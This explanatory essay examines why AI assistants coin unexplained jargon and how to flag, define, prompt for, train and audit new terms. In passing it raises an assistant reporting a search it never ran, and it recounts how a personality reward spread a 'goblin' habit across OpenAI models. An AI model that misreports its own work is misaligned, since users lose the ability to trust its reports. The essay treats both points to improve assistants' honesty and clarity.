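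In the manager's project, an assistant might write "The calendar outranks the template" instead of the literal "If the calendar and the template give different deadlines, use the one in the calendar." The metaphor takes 5 words instead of 15, but it is less exact. The manager can't tell whether the calendar "outranks" the template only on deadlines or also on who writes each section.

A capable model might keep track of what many such metaphors stand for, while a human reader would have to work out each one from the wording. That could explain why people find the style so tiring even when they know all the words.

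So far the idea rests on a few examples that a user picked from conversations with Fable 5. Nobody seems to have counted how often Claude writes this way, or compared it with other models or with human engineers, who are also fond of metaphors. For example, Anthropic's system card calls one question "less load-bearing" for its risk assessment.

The idea also explains only why metaphors could be useful to a model, not how the model came to prefer them. The model might have learned to use them because they kept its notes short, because raters liked them, or because it had read them in other agents' text. Metaphor is therefore better seen as part of the style that needs explaining than as an alternative to the other causes.

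### Telling the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions about when unexplained terms should appear, so developers could test them.

| Possible cause | Strongest evidence so far | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes leak into messages | Invented jargon in Claude's reasoning during training | Compare summaries by the assistant that did the work with summaries by a fresh copy that sees only the result |
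| Raters reward the style | People preferred texts with certain overused words | Give the same prompts to versions of a model from before and after training on ratings |
| Agents copy each other | Groups of agents abbreviated more than people did | Give one agent and a group the same task and the same instructions |
| Metaphors save words | Hand-picked examples | Count metaphors when a message has a tight word limit and when it doesn't |

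Only the first explanation has direct evidence of an assistant inventing jargon while working, but nobody has published a measurement of how much of that jargon reaches users. Of the possible causes of overused words, ratings have the best experimental support, but there is very little experimental evidence that they lead assistants to coin terms. There could easily be more than one cause, since "LC" looks like it came from an assistant's notes, while overuse of "load-bearing" could well come from ratings.

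Researchers could run the test for leaked notes on the manager's template. The assistant that spent the afternoon on it would write one summary. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the old template, the new one and the manager's request, would write another. If "carry set" and "LC" appear only in the first summary, they probably came from the notes. If the fresh copy makes up equally obscure labels, hiding the notes won't solve the problem. The researchers would have to remove any labels the assistant had left in the new template, since the fresh copy could repeat them. They would also need many such tasks, because a single pair of summaries could differ by chance.

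Other companies could run the same test on their own assistants. Public complaints are a poor basis for comparing assistants, because Claude has forums where hundreds of programmers discuss its habits every day. Some users find OpenAI's models much easier to read, but others have noticed Codex using "load-bearing" too. OpenAI has also had to deal with models that kept mentioning goblins.

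## How to mark and define a new term

When an assistant coins a term, the reader needs to know that the assistant coined it and what it means. The steps below cover both, in the order an assistant would take them. No experiment has tested the whole procedure. Some steps follow from the experiments on names or from AI developers' published guidance, but the advice on definitions and examples rests mostly on argument.

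### Look for an established term first

Suppose the assistant is writing the manager's ten-page guide to cutting paperwork and wants a name for the way reports grow. It should search for a description, such as "reports get longer because nobody removes sections", which can turn up a term from a field it hadn't considered. It should also search for the exact name it has in mind, in case people already use that name for something else. Such clashes happen easily with compounds of familiar words, as they did with many of the candidates for PhantomBench.

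If an established term fits, the assistant should use it and define it. If a term is close but not quite right, the assistant can mention it and say how the manager's problem differs from what the term describes.

A model's memory is a poor substitute for a search. The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Willison quotes, gives June 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. A term that caught on in August 2026 could be common on the web but missing from the model's memory.

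OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives similar guidance on facts in general. A model that isn't confident should use a tool to find out more, hedge its answer or explain that it can't give a confident one. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI wants the model to look it up, and counts answering with a figure from the 2022 census as a violation because that figure is probably out of date.

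An assistant that finds no term should be careful how it says so.

| Wording | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "There is no term for this." | No field has a name for it |
| "I don't know of a standard term for this." | The assistant can't recall one |
| "I searched for descriptions of this and found no standard term." | The assistant ran that search and found none |
| "The closest term I found is 'ratchet effect', which economists use for public spending." | The search turned up a source that uses the term that way |

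An assistant can rarely know that "There is no term for this" is true, because some small field may have a name for the problem. If one does, the statement is a confident wrong answer, which OpenAI ranks below every other outcome, including no answer.

"I don't know of a standard term" isn't much help from an assistant that could have searched and didn't, because it can be true even when a standard term exists. After a search, the assistant can say what it looked for, so the user can try other words or ask someone in the field.

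The assistant must have run the search before it writes "I searched and found nothing." It should check that claim against the results of the session's tool calls, which are the model's requests to search, edit a file or run a program. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, includes a sample instruction to check every progress report this way.

### Say whose term it is

A few words at the first use are enough: "I'll call this the reporting ratchet, which is my own name for it."

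"I'll call this" may not be enough on its own to show that a term is new, because people also use phrases like it when they apply an existing term. A doctor who says "I'd call this a sprain" is making a diagnosis with an established word, and a manager could read "I'd call this a supervision paradox" the same way.

Punctuation is even less reliable, since quotation marks could mean that the writer is quoting someone. Capital letters and bold type make a term look official, and "known as" implies that other people use it.

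The best way to mark a new term also depends on its form. Readers can see that "reportflation" is made up, so it mainly needs a definition. An existing word used in a new sense needs a warning that the usual meaning doesn't apply, as in "I'm using 'sediment' to mean old paragraphs that nobody has removed." An abbreviation should follow the full phrase the first time, although it is often easier to keep writing the full phrase, such as "initial verification".

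Several of the rules on honesty, uncertainty and clear writing in OpenAI's October 2025 spec apply to coined terms, though none of them mentions such terms. Under one rule, models should not mislead people by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. If the manager is about to tell a director that the reporting ratchet is a recognised effect, the fact that the assistant coined the term is that kind of information.

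The word "deliberately" leaves out cases where a model produces a familiar-sounding compound without keeping track of where it came from. Two of OpenAI's other rules apply regardless of intent. Models should be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and they should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. Both rules favour flagging a new term, because a manager who knows the term is new won't search for research on it or present it to the director as a finding.

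A made-up word in a short story doesn't need to be marked as new, because the user doesn't expect it to be real. Similarly, OpenAI allows a model to make up government statistics for a satirical article, since the user doesn't expect them to be true.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is most relevant when a user asks about a term that doesn't exist, as the manager did with the second assistant.

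### Do flags clutter the text?

In the Fable 5.1 system prompt, as Willison quotes it, Anthropic asks Claude to keep disclaimers brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. A flag such as "my own name for it" fits that instruction because it is only five words and the assistant needs to write it only once per document. If an answer needs five flags, it has five new terms, and the assistant should remove most of the terms, not just the flags.

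A plain phrase such as "leftover sections" doesn't need a flag. A reasonable test is whether a newcomer would understand the phrase correctly without wanting to look it up.

Flagging plain phrases could also come across as fussy. OpenAI considers it condescending for a model to reply that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth when a user calls it their favourite state. A note that "leftover sections" is not a standard term would be similarly unwelcome.

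Experiments with made-up diagnoses suggest that flagging a term as new may also make an explanation less convincing. That is a reason to flag it, because the flag removes only the unjustified confidence that the name added.

### Define it in words the reader knows

Here is a definition that doesn't help:

> The reporting ratchet is baseline lock-in driven by legacy content.

The manager now has three terms to look up and no explanation. A definition should contain no other coined terms and no jargon the reader doesn't use.

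To check a definition, the assistant can substitute it for the term and see whether the sentence still makes sense. "The reporting ratchet is worst in finance" becomes "The habit of adding sections and never removing them is worst in finance", which works. "The way out is to reset the baseline" fails the test because the assistant never defined "baseline".

The description should usually come before the name. Suppose an assistant tells a manager, "People add sections to a report and nobody removes them. I'll call this the reporting ratchet." The manager understands the problem before reaching the label, and will still understand it if they forget the label. If the name came first, the manager would have to remember it without yet knowing what it meant. Writing the description first also lets the assistant notice when the description is enough and no name is needed.

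Defining a term doesn't make the claim behind it true. The assistant hasn't seen the manager's reports, so it should write that people are "probably" adding sections and not removing them. If it only flags the name as new, the manager may not realize that the cause is a guess.

### Give a case inside it and a near case outside it

Even a clear definition can leave the manager unsure what the term covers. For example, it may not be clear whether the term applies to an appendix that was added and never removed, if nobody on the team reads it but a regulator requires it every week.

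The assistant can show what the term covers with two examples. An appendix that someone added for last year's audit and then forgot is part of the reporting ratchet, but the regulator's appendix isn't, because somebody outside the team still needs it.

The second example works because it is so close to the first. Both are appendices that the team doesn't read, so the manager can see that the difference is whether anyone needs them. "A long email isn't a reporting ratchet" is also true, but it wouldn't help the manager decide what to cut.

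One pair of examples can still mislead, because a manager who has seen only appendices might think the term covers nothing else. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns of a similar problem with examples written for Claude, and advises covering edge cases and varying the examples enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. Later in the ten-page guide, the assistant could add a chart and a summary paragraph as examples.

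Writing the near case also tests the assistant's own idea. If the assistant can't decide whether the regulator's appendix counts, it doesn't yet have a definition and should describe the problem without naming it.

### Use one term for one thing

A coined term should stay the same throughout a text, even though many people learn at school not to repeat words. If the guide has "reporting ratchet" on page 1, "report creep" on page 3 and "section build-up" on page 5, the manager has to work out whether these are three problems or one. The manager can't look up coined terms in a dictionary to see whether they are synonyms, and has only the guide to go by.

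The best way for an assistant to vary its wording and avoid overusing a term is to use "this" or a plain description, because a second label for the same thing would confuse readers again. Anthropic similarly advises people who write prompts with labelled parts to use consistent, descriptive names for the labels.

The assistant should also avoid using one term for two things. If it introduces "reporting ratchet" for sections that nobody removes, it shouldn't later apply the term to a report that has grown because the team took on more projects, unless it says it is widening the term and revises the definition.

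### Drop it when it stops helping

A writer often can't tell at the first mention whether a term will be useful, but the assistant can check by counting how often it appears in the finished draft. If it appears only once or twice, a description would probably be better. OpenAI tells models to leave out a detail they are uncertain about if the response doesn't need it, and many coined labels are easy to leave out.

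The assistant also has good reason to drop a term if it finds an established one halfway through the project, or if the manager keeps saying "report creep" instead of the assistant's term.

If the manager has already seen the old term, the assistant should announce the change: "I've been calling this the reporting ratchet. I'll say 'report creep' from now on, as you do." Otherwise the manager may think report creep is a new problem.

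The assistant should also correct its notes, because a dropped term that stays in them could easily reappear. Anthropic recommends giving Fable 5 a place to record lessons from earlier work and telling it to update existing notes instead of adding duplicates, and to delete notes that turn out to be wrong.

### Three versions of the same answer

These are three ways to answer the manager's original question about why the weekly reports keep getting longer.

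With an undeclared label:

> That's the reporting ratchet. The way out is to reset the baseline.

With a flagged and defined label:

> Your reports are probably growing because people add sections and nobody removes them. I'll call this the "reporting ratchet", which is my own name for it, not a standard term. It includes an appendix someone added for last year's audit and forgot, but not one your regulator wants every week, even if your team never reads it. You can undo the ratchet by cutting any optional section that nobody has asked about in the last month.

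With no label:

> Your reports are probably growing because people add sections and nobody removes them. You could cut any optional section that nobody has asked about in the last month.

For a one-off answer, the version with no label is best. It takes 26 words, and the manager can act on it immediately. The flagged version has the same explanation and advice, plus 50 words that introduce a name and define it. Those extra words don't help the manager if the conversation ends there.

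A name would be more useful if the manager and the assistant spent three months cutting paperwork across several departments. It would save them from describing the problem each time, and the two examples would help them sort difficult cases in the same way. If the label takes 50 words to introduce and replaces the 12-word phrase from the earlier calculation, it starts to save words at about the sixth use, which a three-month project could reach in a day.

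They should still choose a plainer name, such as "leftover sections", which needs only a short definition and no flag. If the manager wants to keep the ratchet image, the flag should mention the economists' "ratchet effect".

The undeclared version is the shortest at 12 words, but it suits neither situation. It would be fine as a message between two people who already agree on what "reporting ratchet" and "baseline" mean.

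### Working notes and the final summary

During those three months, the assistant will also develop its own shorthand. Anthropic warns developers that after many tool calls, Fable 5 can write text that is hard to follow, with dense shorthand and references to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic offers a sample instruction developers can add to reduce the problem.

Anthropic's instruction allows the model to use shorthand between tool calls, when it is thinking out loud. The final summary is for someone who saw none of that work. Anthropic tells the model, "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs," so the model should leave those terms out of the summary unless it introduces them again.

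A later line in the same instruction is stricter and advises against "labels you made up earlier", with no exception for a label that the model has properly reintroduced. A sensible way to combine the two lines is to drop working labels by default and explain the ones the user will run into anyway. If "LC" is now a column heading in the manager's template, a summary that avoids it won't help the manager read the template. Anthropic similarly asks that each file or other identifier get its own plain-language clause.

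The instruction also covers the order of the summary. The outcome should come first, followed by the one or two things the model needs from the user, each explained as if new. Earlier, the assistant finished work on the template with "Carry set is gated on the LC pass. Parked 4 orphans, so the Friday path is clean." A summary that followed Anthropic's advice might be:

> Friday's report can go out as usual. Four sections have no owner, so I've left them out for now. Who should look after them? Once someone has checked the old material, I'll move the sections you want to keep.

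The manager learns in the first sentence that Friday is safe, and can't miss the question about the four sections. In the original, the manager had to know what "orphans" were to realise that they needed owners.

If the summary is still too long, the assistant should leave something out. Anthropic advises shortening text by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than compressing it into fragments, abbreviations or jargon. The assistant could cut the last sentence of the summary if the manager doesn't need to do anything about the old material.

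It can be hard to tell whether a text is a note. Some users want to follow a long task as it happens, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for regular progress updates from Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which tend to write few. The model writes these updates between tool calls, where the Fable 5 instruction allows shorthand, but people read them. Plans have the same problem. It is safer to write plainly whenever a person is likely to read the text, whether or not the work is finished.

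Anthropic has continued to address both subjects, listing writing density as a topic in its Fable 5.1 guide and final reports as one in its Fable 5.2 guide. It also tells developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another. A developer who copies the Fable 5 instruction into a product running on Fable 5.2 should therefore check that it still helps.

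### When a third person reads the document

After a few weeks, the manager may well write, "Is the finance report ratcheting too?" Both of them now use the term, so the assistant would waste the manager's time by defining it again.

The director wasn't part of the conversation and, like the new partners in the tangram experiment, needs a longer description. The assistant can't see the director's face or hear a hesitant "okay", so it has to include that description in the document.

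The assistant first needs to be told that the director will read the document. Anthropic suggests that users tell Fable 5 who the work is for and what that person needs from it, because the model tends to do better when given the reason for a request. "This is for our director, who wants to know what we can stop producing" would be enough to show the assistant that "reporting ratchet" needs replacing or explaining.

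Users often forget to say this. When they do, the assistant should assume that other people will read a document, though a chat reply may stay with the manager. By default, OpenAI wants answers to be polite and appropriate enough for the user to show to a coworker, a teacher or a doctor. That rule is about tone, but vocabulary a coworker can't understand is a bigger problem than a tone they find too casual.

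In a shared document, the wording that marks a term as new has to make sense to readers who haven't seen the conversation. If a manager signs a guide that the assistant wrote, a director who reads "I'll call this the reporting ratchet" will think the manager coined the term. "In this guide, 'reporting ratchet' means…" avoids that confusion and makes clear that the definition applies to this document.

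Someone who reads only the slide titles, or one paragraph pasted into an email, won't see a definition on page 1. Headings, column names and file names have no room for a definition, so plain words are better there. "Sections nobody has asked for" is a clumsy column heading, but a new employee can understand it without an explanation.

A glossary is useful in a long project if each entry has the definition, the two examples and a note that the term is the team's own. The note also helps keep the assistant from mistaking the term for an established one in a later session. But a glossary doesn't replace explaining a term where it first appears.

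If the manager asks the assistant to correct the spelling in a colleague's memo, the assistant shouldn't add a new term for the colleague's main idea, even an apt one. OpenAI tells models not to change parts of a text that the user didn't ask them to change. If a term would help, the assistant can suggest one separately.

Before sending the guide to the director, the manager could ask someone outside the project to read it and mark every unfamiliar term. Anthropic similarly recommends showing prompts to a colleague who knows little about the task. A second assistant could do a quick first check, but it may understand shorthand that would confuse the director.

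## How an assistant could be trained or prompted to do this

A user or developer can instruct an assistant to flag and define its new terms, or a developer can train a model to do so without being asked. Instructions are much quicker to try, and many people have tried them, but their reports are anecdotal. These people changed a setting, read the next few days' output and wrote down their impressions, usually without comparing answers to the same questions before and after the change.

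### Where an instruction goes

Claude Code has two main places for standing instructions about writing. An output style is a text file that becomes part of the system prompt and applies to every reply. A file called CLAUDE.md holds notes about a project, and Claude Code adds it as a user message after the system prompt.

According to Mcp.directory, Claude Code saves the choice of output style on one person's computer, while a team can share CLAUDE.md along with its code. A new style takes effect only in a new session. A custom style also removes Claude Code's own coding instructions unless the style file is set to keep them, so someone who only wanted plainer prose could also get less careful code.

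The most upvoted fix in the Reddit thread about Claude's jargon was to use output styles, because Claude receives them before CLAUDE.md. But Anthropic's *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, the Chinese edition of its prompting guide for that model, gives developers a paragraph about writing style to put preferably in the user's message, or else in the system prompt. The two recommendations concern different models, and neither source includes measurements of how well its recommendation works.

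### What users found

Mcp.directory first gave Claude a list of banned words, and Claude replaced "blast radius" with "impact surface". It also told Claude to "write simply", and Claude began defining "API" in an article for software developers, who use the term every day.

Its next rule was to define any "non-dictionary term" in 12 words or fewer at first use. This is better, but "carry set" and "reporting ratchet" contain only dictionary words, so an assistant could follow the rule and leave both unexplained. The rule also doesn't require the assistant to say that it coined the term, so a manager who reads a good definition of the reporting ratchet may still think that researchers named it.

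Mcp.directory also suggests giving Claude a target of 60–70 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. The formula uses only the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

This formula gives "That's the reporting ratchet. The way out is to reset the baseline" a score of about 81, which counts as easy. The version without a label, which tells the manager that people add sections and nobody removes them, scores about 57 and misses the target. An assistant that revised its answer to raise the score could therefore replace the clear explanation with the obscure one.

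The most reliable method mcp.directory found was a second pass, in which the user asks Claude which terms in its draft are undefined, then asks for a rewrite without them. Claude Code can automate this with a hook, a check that runs when Claude finishes a reply and can send the reply back for changes up to eight times in a row. The sample hook looks for ten expressions, such as "blast radius", so it would miss a label Claude had just made up. A more useful check would flag every phrase that a newcomer to the project couldn't look up.

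Other users had less success. The Daily Claude describes someone who tried output styles, project prompts and changes to CLAUDE.md, then paused their side projects because they couldn't face reading Opus 5's prose. The most common workarounds in the comments were to go back to an older model or ask Claude to explain again in plain terms. Claude Code's "Concise" style gives the result first and drops the preamble. That reduces padding, but it could easily leave in a two-word label because the label is so short.

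### A controlled English from aircraft manuals

Some programmers have borrowed a stricter set of rules called Simplified Technical English (ASD-STE100). It began in the 1980s, when European airlines wanted maintenance manuals that mechanics with limited English could understand. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, most of them with only one approved meaning. For example, "follow" means "come after", so writers use "obey the instructions" instead of "follow the instructions".

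The restriction on meanings helps prevent coined terms by ruling out new senses of old words, such as "sediment" for old paragraphs. But the standard has to let companies add technical names for their own parts and tools, since a dictionary of 900 words could not name every part of an aircraft. An assistant could introduce "carry set" in the same way, as the name of a thing in the project.

*Pairing with AI #2* (2026), a blog post by a programmer who uses Claude Code, describes an output style based on the standard. In an earlier response from Opus 5, a tool's suggestions were "the product" and its acknowledgement was "garnish", which shouldn't be able to "take the meal down". After a few days with the new style, the programmer reported no strange analogies, invented jargon or switching between synonyms.

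The style leaves out most of the standard, including the full dictionary, which the programmer thought would be too limiting. So if the style worked, the limit on vocabulary probably wasn't the reason. A rule added later was to put the main clause first. In the programmer's example, a sentence that began "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds" now begins "The behavior still holds", and a short sentence at the end mentions the deleted comment. The rule made the example much easier to follow, but it didn't remove the phrase "the spec keeps it honest", and a reader still has to work out how a specification does that.

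The programmer also found that Claude's Fable and Sonnet models didn't have the problem, but a commenter in the Reddit thread had called Sonnet 5 and Fable the worst offenders. The two people may have been doing different work or have different ideas of what is readable, and we can't tell which from reports like these.

### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic tells developers that Fable 5.1 rarely uses clichés or leaves terms unexplained. In some cases, though, its text is denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Katie Parrott, a writer at the media company Every, had been "burned by two Claude models in a row" but liked Fable 5.1's style. Neither account includes a count of unexplained terms.

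People who use the Claude app can't easily tell whether an improvement comes from the model or its instructions, because Anthropic changed the app's system prompt as well. The new prompt instructs Claude to be brief and to give a high-level summary when someone wants an explanation, unless they ask for depth. Claude might then leave out definitions, since that is an easy way to shorten an answer. Willison also found that Anthropic doesn't publish every instruction the app uses, or the system prompt for Claude Code.

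For the dense passages, Anthropic offers developers a paragraph about "mannered prose", which it defines as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. One example is "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". The paragraph explains why this is bad for readers and tells the model to use a literal phrase if there is one. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, argues that the paragraph works better than "be concise" because it identifies what to remove and what to replace it with. In the tutorial's example, a budgeting app that gives "your budget a clearer runway" becomes one that "can save you time".

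The paragraph would probably discourage "reporting ratchet", because it is a metaphor. It doesn't cover "LC" or "carry set", which are abbreviations rather than flourishes.

Another part of the guide is useful for coined terms, although Anthropic wrote it for a different purpose. At low effort, a setting that makes the model do less work on each answer, Fable 5.1 searches less and relies more on memory. Anthropic suggests telling it that a name it doesn't confidently recognise is "the thing to verify". A developer could extend that instruction to names the assistant is about to introduce.

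The guide also has an instruction for summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The model is to keep names exactly but may condense its own explanations. The summary could therefore keep a coined term without its definition, leaving the model with no record that it coined the term. Adding an instruction to keep the definition and origin of any term the model coined should prevent this.

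Here is an instruction that combines these lessons, written for this example and untested:

> Use an established term if one fits. Otherwise, describe the thing in plain words. Coin a name only if the text will need it several times. Before you use the name, explain what it covers and say that it is yours. Don't flag or define words this reader already knows.

It contains no sample term because an assistant may copy the examples in its prompt, as it did when Willison tested the app's new prompt. That prompt includes an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Claude offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. A close match isn't surprising, since he had copied the example's question, but a prompt that mentioned "reporting ratchet" might well lead an assistant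 to use that term more often.

Developers should also review such instructions when they change models. Many prompts contain rules against bullet points because earlier Claude models used too many. Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, and Anthropic now advises removing those rules. An instruction to define every term could become a nuisance in the same way.

### Training on pairs of answers

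The training design described here is a proposal. It uses a common method in which people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. A standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If answer A is 2 points ahead, it has an 88% chance. The assistant is then trained to write answers that score well.

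A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only from the difference between their scores, so anything the two answers share cancels out. If the answers differ in several ways, the model can attribute the preference to any of them. For example, if the answer that flags its coined term also contains better advice, people will prefer it, but the reward model may learn nothing about flagging.

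Each pair should therefore differ in one respect. Suppose the manager is writing a guide for the whole company, will refer to the same problem on every page and has decided to keep the ratchet name. A developer could write the same sentence four ways:

| | No definition | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| **No flag** | The reporting ratchet is worst in finance. | The reporting ratchet, the habit of adding sections and never removing them, is worst in finance. |
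| **Flag** | The reporting ratchet, our own name for a problem, is worst in finance. | The reporting ratchet, our own name for the habit of adding sections and never removing them, is worst in finance. |

Comparing the two sentences in the right-hand column teaches the assistant the value of the flag, and comparing the two in the bottom row teaches it the value of the definition. The developer should leave out the comparison between the sentence with only a flag and the sentence with only a definition, because they differ in both respects.

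Flags and definitions always add words, so a reward model trained only on these pairs could learn that longer answers are better. The training set also needs pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred. For the manager's original question about long reports, the plain answer should rank above the one with a flagged and defined label. If someone asks what to call a project that keeps taking on work nobody agreed to, "scope creep" should rank above any new name, however well the assistant defines it.

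### Scoring need, flag and definition separately

The person or model comparing the answers needs a scoring guide. Training with the obvious guide, which gives one point each if a coined term is needed, flagged and defined, would teach the assistant to coin more terms. An answer with an unnecessary term would score 2 if it flagged and defined the term well, while an answer with no coined term would score 0.

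In training, an answer could lose 2 points for each coined term the reader doesn't need, 1 point for not flagging a coined term as new, 1 point for not defining it, and 1 point for leaving out a name the reader needed. These weights are only illustrative.

| Answer | One-off question | Company-wide guide |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared label, no definition | −4 | −2 |
| Flagged and defined label | −2 | 0 |
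| Plain description | 0 | −1 |

The plain description now scores best for the one-off question, and the flagged label scores best for the guide. Without the penalty for leaving out a needed name, the assistant could get a perfect score by never coining a term.

The developer should record each mark as well as the total. The total could improve by a similar amount whether an assistant learned to coin half as many terms or to flag twice as many.

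The guide also depends on knowing which terms are established. The developer should search for each term and record the source, because a label based on a model's memory could teach the assistant to flag terms that other people already use.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company accidentally taught its models a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and became even more common with GPT-5.4.

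The main clue was "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give the answers that mentioned the creatures a higher score.

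That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as the model mentioned goblins more often with those instructions, its mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred, and describes how later training could then strengthen it, because answers that contain a rewarded habit can end up among the training examples. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples.

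In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to suppress the habit in Codex with an instruction. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and ruled out goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

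The effect of rewarding flags could spread in a similar way. Suppose a developer rewards "my own name for it" only in long guides, where readers often need it. The model could start using the phrase in short replies and next to words that aren't new. If the developer then trained the next model on those replies, that model might use the phrase even more.

To reduce the risk, the preferred answers should use many wordings to flag new terms. The developer can also use OpenAI's comparison to check whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a flag on tasks that call for no new terms. If it does, it has learned to reward the phrase itself.

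### Side effects and examples that guard against them

As the goblin case shows, the most obvious risk is that the assistant will flag ordinary words, and even a small error rate would annoy readers. Suppose a long guide contains 1,000 phrases that an assistant could flag, of which 10 are coined. If it flags 9 of those 10 and just 2% of the rest, about 20 of its 29 flags will be wrong. The training set therefore needs many pairs in which the preferred answer has no flag. Some should use plain phrases such as "leftover sections", and others should use established compounds that look invented, such as "digital divide".

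A penalty for coined terms could also teach an assistant to avoid any term it isn't sure about in its own writing. Similarly, PhantomBench found that models that abstain on made-up terms also tend to abstain on rare real ones. The assistant might replace "acidogenesis" with "a chemical process", which avoids the penalty but tells a chemist less. OpenAI also had to separate legitimate uses of a word from unwanted ones when it looked for other creatures in its training data, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

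The safeguard here is a set of answer pairs built around rare but real terms, each with a source, in which the answer with the exact term ranks above the one with a vague paraphrase. A good example would be "acceleration trap", Bruch and Menges's term for overloaded companies. Because the term sounds invented, the set should also include a pair in which an answer that credits them ranks above one that wrongly calls the term the assistant's own.

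Needless definitions are harder to prevent with fixed examples because whether a reader needs a definition depends on the reader. The developer can use the same pair of answers, one with a definition and one without, in two examples that differ only in who is asking. A programmer who asks about "idempotent" operations in a code review should get the answer without the definition, and a manager who has to approve the same change should get the answer with it. An assistant that always or never defines the word will get one of the two examples wrong.

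Training could also make coined terms harder to notice. Graders are more likely to spot "reportflation" than "sediment" used in a new sense, so penalizing only the terms they catch would push the assistant toward terms like "sediment". Something similar happened without training when mcp.directory banned "blast radius". The developer should insert all four forms of coined term in similar numbers and tell the graders where each one is.

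Finally, some examples should include a user who asks for a new name. If the manager wants something catchy for a slide, "the reporting ratchet" should count as a better answer than a paragraph of plain description, and the assistant doesn't need to say it made the term up.

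## How to measure whether new terms are needed, flagged and understood

Suppose a developer has trained the manager's assistant to flag and define its coined terms, and wants to know whether the training worked. Asking the assistant won't settle it, because it keeps no record of which phrases it made up. The developer needs an audit, which could have five steps:

1. Collect answers to a fixed set of requests.
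2. Extract every phrase that could be a term.
3. Look each phrase up in a large collection of text.
4. Have people sort the phrases with no recorded use into coined terms and rare but real ones.
5. Score each coined term on whether the reader needed it, whether the assistant flagged it and whether the assistant defined it.

No published benchmark seems to measure whether new terms in assistants' explanations are needed, flagged and understood. Kim and colleagues score words that models coin, but only in Korean, from supplied word parts or in simulated online communities. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) compares slang from models with slang from people. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) includes 2,990 test questions on whether a word in a passage is jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. These questions could help an assistant decide which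 words to define, but not which words to flag as its own coinages.

### Collecting answers and finding candidates

The test requests should include one-off questions, long guides and summaries of long tasks, because assistants may coin terms for different reasons in each. A few should ask the assistant to name something, since coining a term is then the right response. Each request also needs a stated reader, because otherwise nobody can judge whether a new term was needed.

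To find candidate terms, a program can list every noun phrase, abbreviation and capitalised expression in the answers. An audit shouldn't rely on phrases that announce a new word, such as "I'll call this", because searching for them would mostly find terms the assistant had flagged, and so overstate how often it flags new terms. Kim and colleagues used nine such phrases, along with other clues, to build their lexicon, and they are a sensible shortcut for that purpose.

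The program must also keep rare phrases. *NeoN* (Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds new Polish words on the web. Dropping words that appeared in only a few documents cut the tool's list from 186,422 candidates to 33,801 and lost only two known new words. But an audit should catch terms like "carry set", which might appear in only one answer.

### Looking terms up and sorting them

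The lookup can work like the corpus check in PhantomBench, where a phrase with no exact match counts as unattested. It should also search for plural and hyphenated forms, and the texts it searches should be recent enough to include terms that became common this year.

People then have to sort the unattested phrases, and they need context to do it. Kim and colleagues gave their LLM judge dated examples of each word in use. The sorters could similarly see the assistant's answer, the nearest search results and any established term with a similar meaning. Two people can sort each phrase independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Including some phrases whose status the developer already knows would show how reliable the sorters are.

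Sorting matters because automatic lists include many words that aren't neologisms. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 19% of the 2,000 top-ranked candidates were neologisms. After automated checks, a human annotator confirmed 95.5% of a sample of the accepted words.

A reference list can also be incomplete. Late in its filtering, NeoN had 1,740 candidates, of which 536 were on a list of known new words. Measured against that list, its precision was 31%. Human reviewers accepted 1,385 of the candidates, or 80%, so most of the apparent mistakes were new words missing from the list.

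Neither project looked for familiar words used in new senses, such as "sediment" for old paragraphs, and a lookup can't find them. So people have to read at least a sample of the answers in full.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. The lookup marks 60 phrases as unattested. Human sorters decide that 45 are coined and 15 are rare but real. Precision is the share of marked phrases that really are coined:

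precision = 45 / 60 = 75%

Readers then go through the same answers closely and find 15 old words used in new senses, all of which the lookup missed. Recall is the share of all coined terms that the lookup found:

recall = 45 / (45 + 15) = 45 / 60 = 75%

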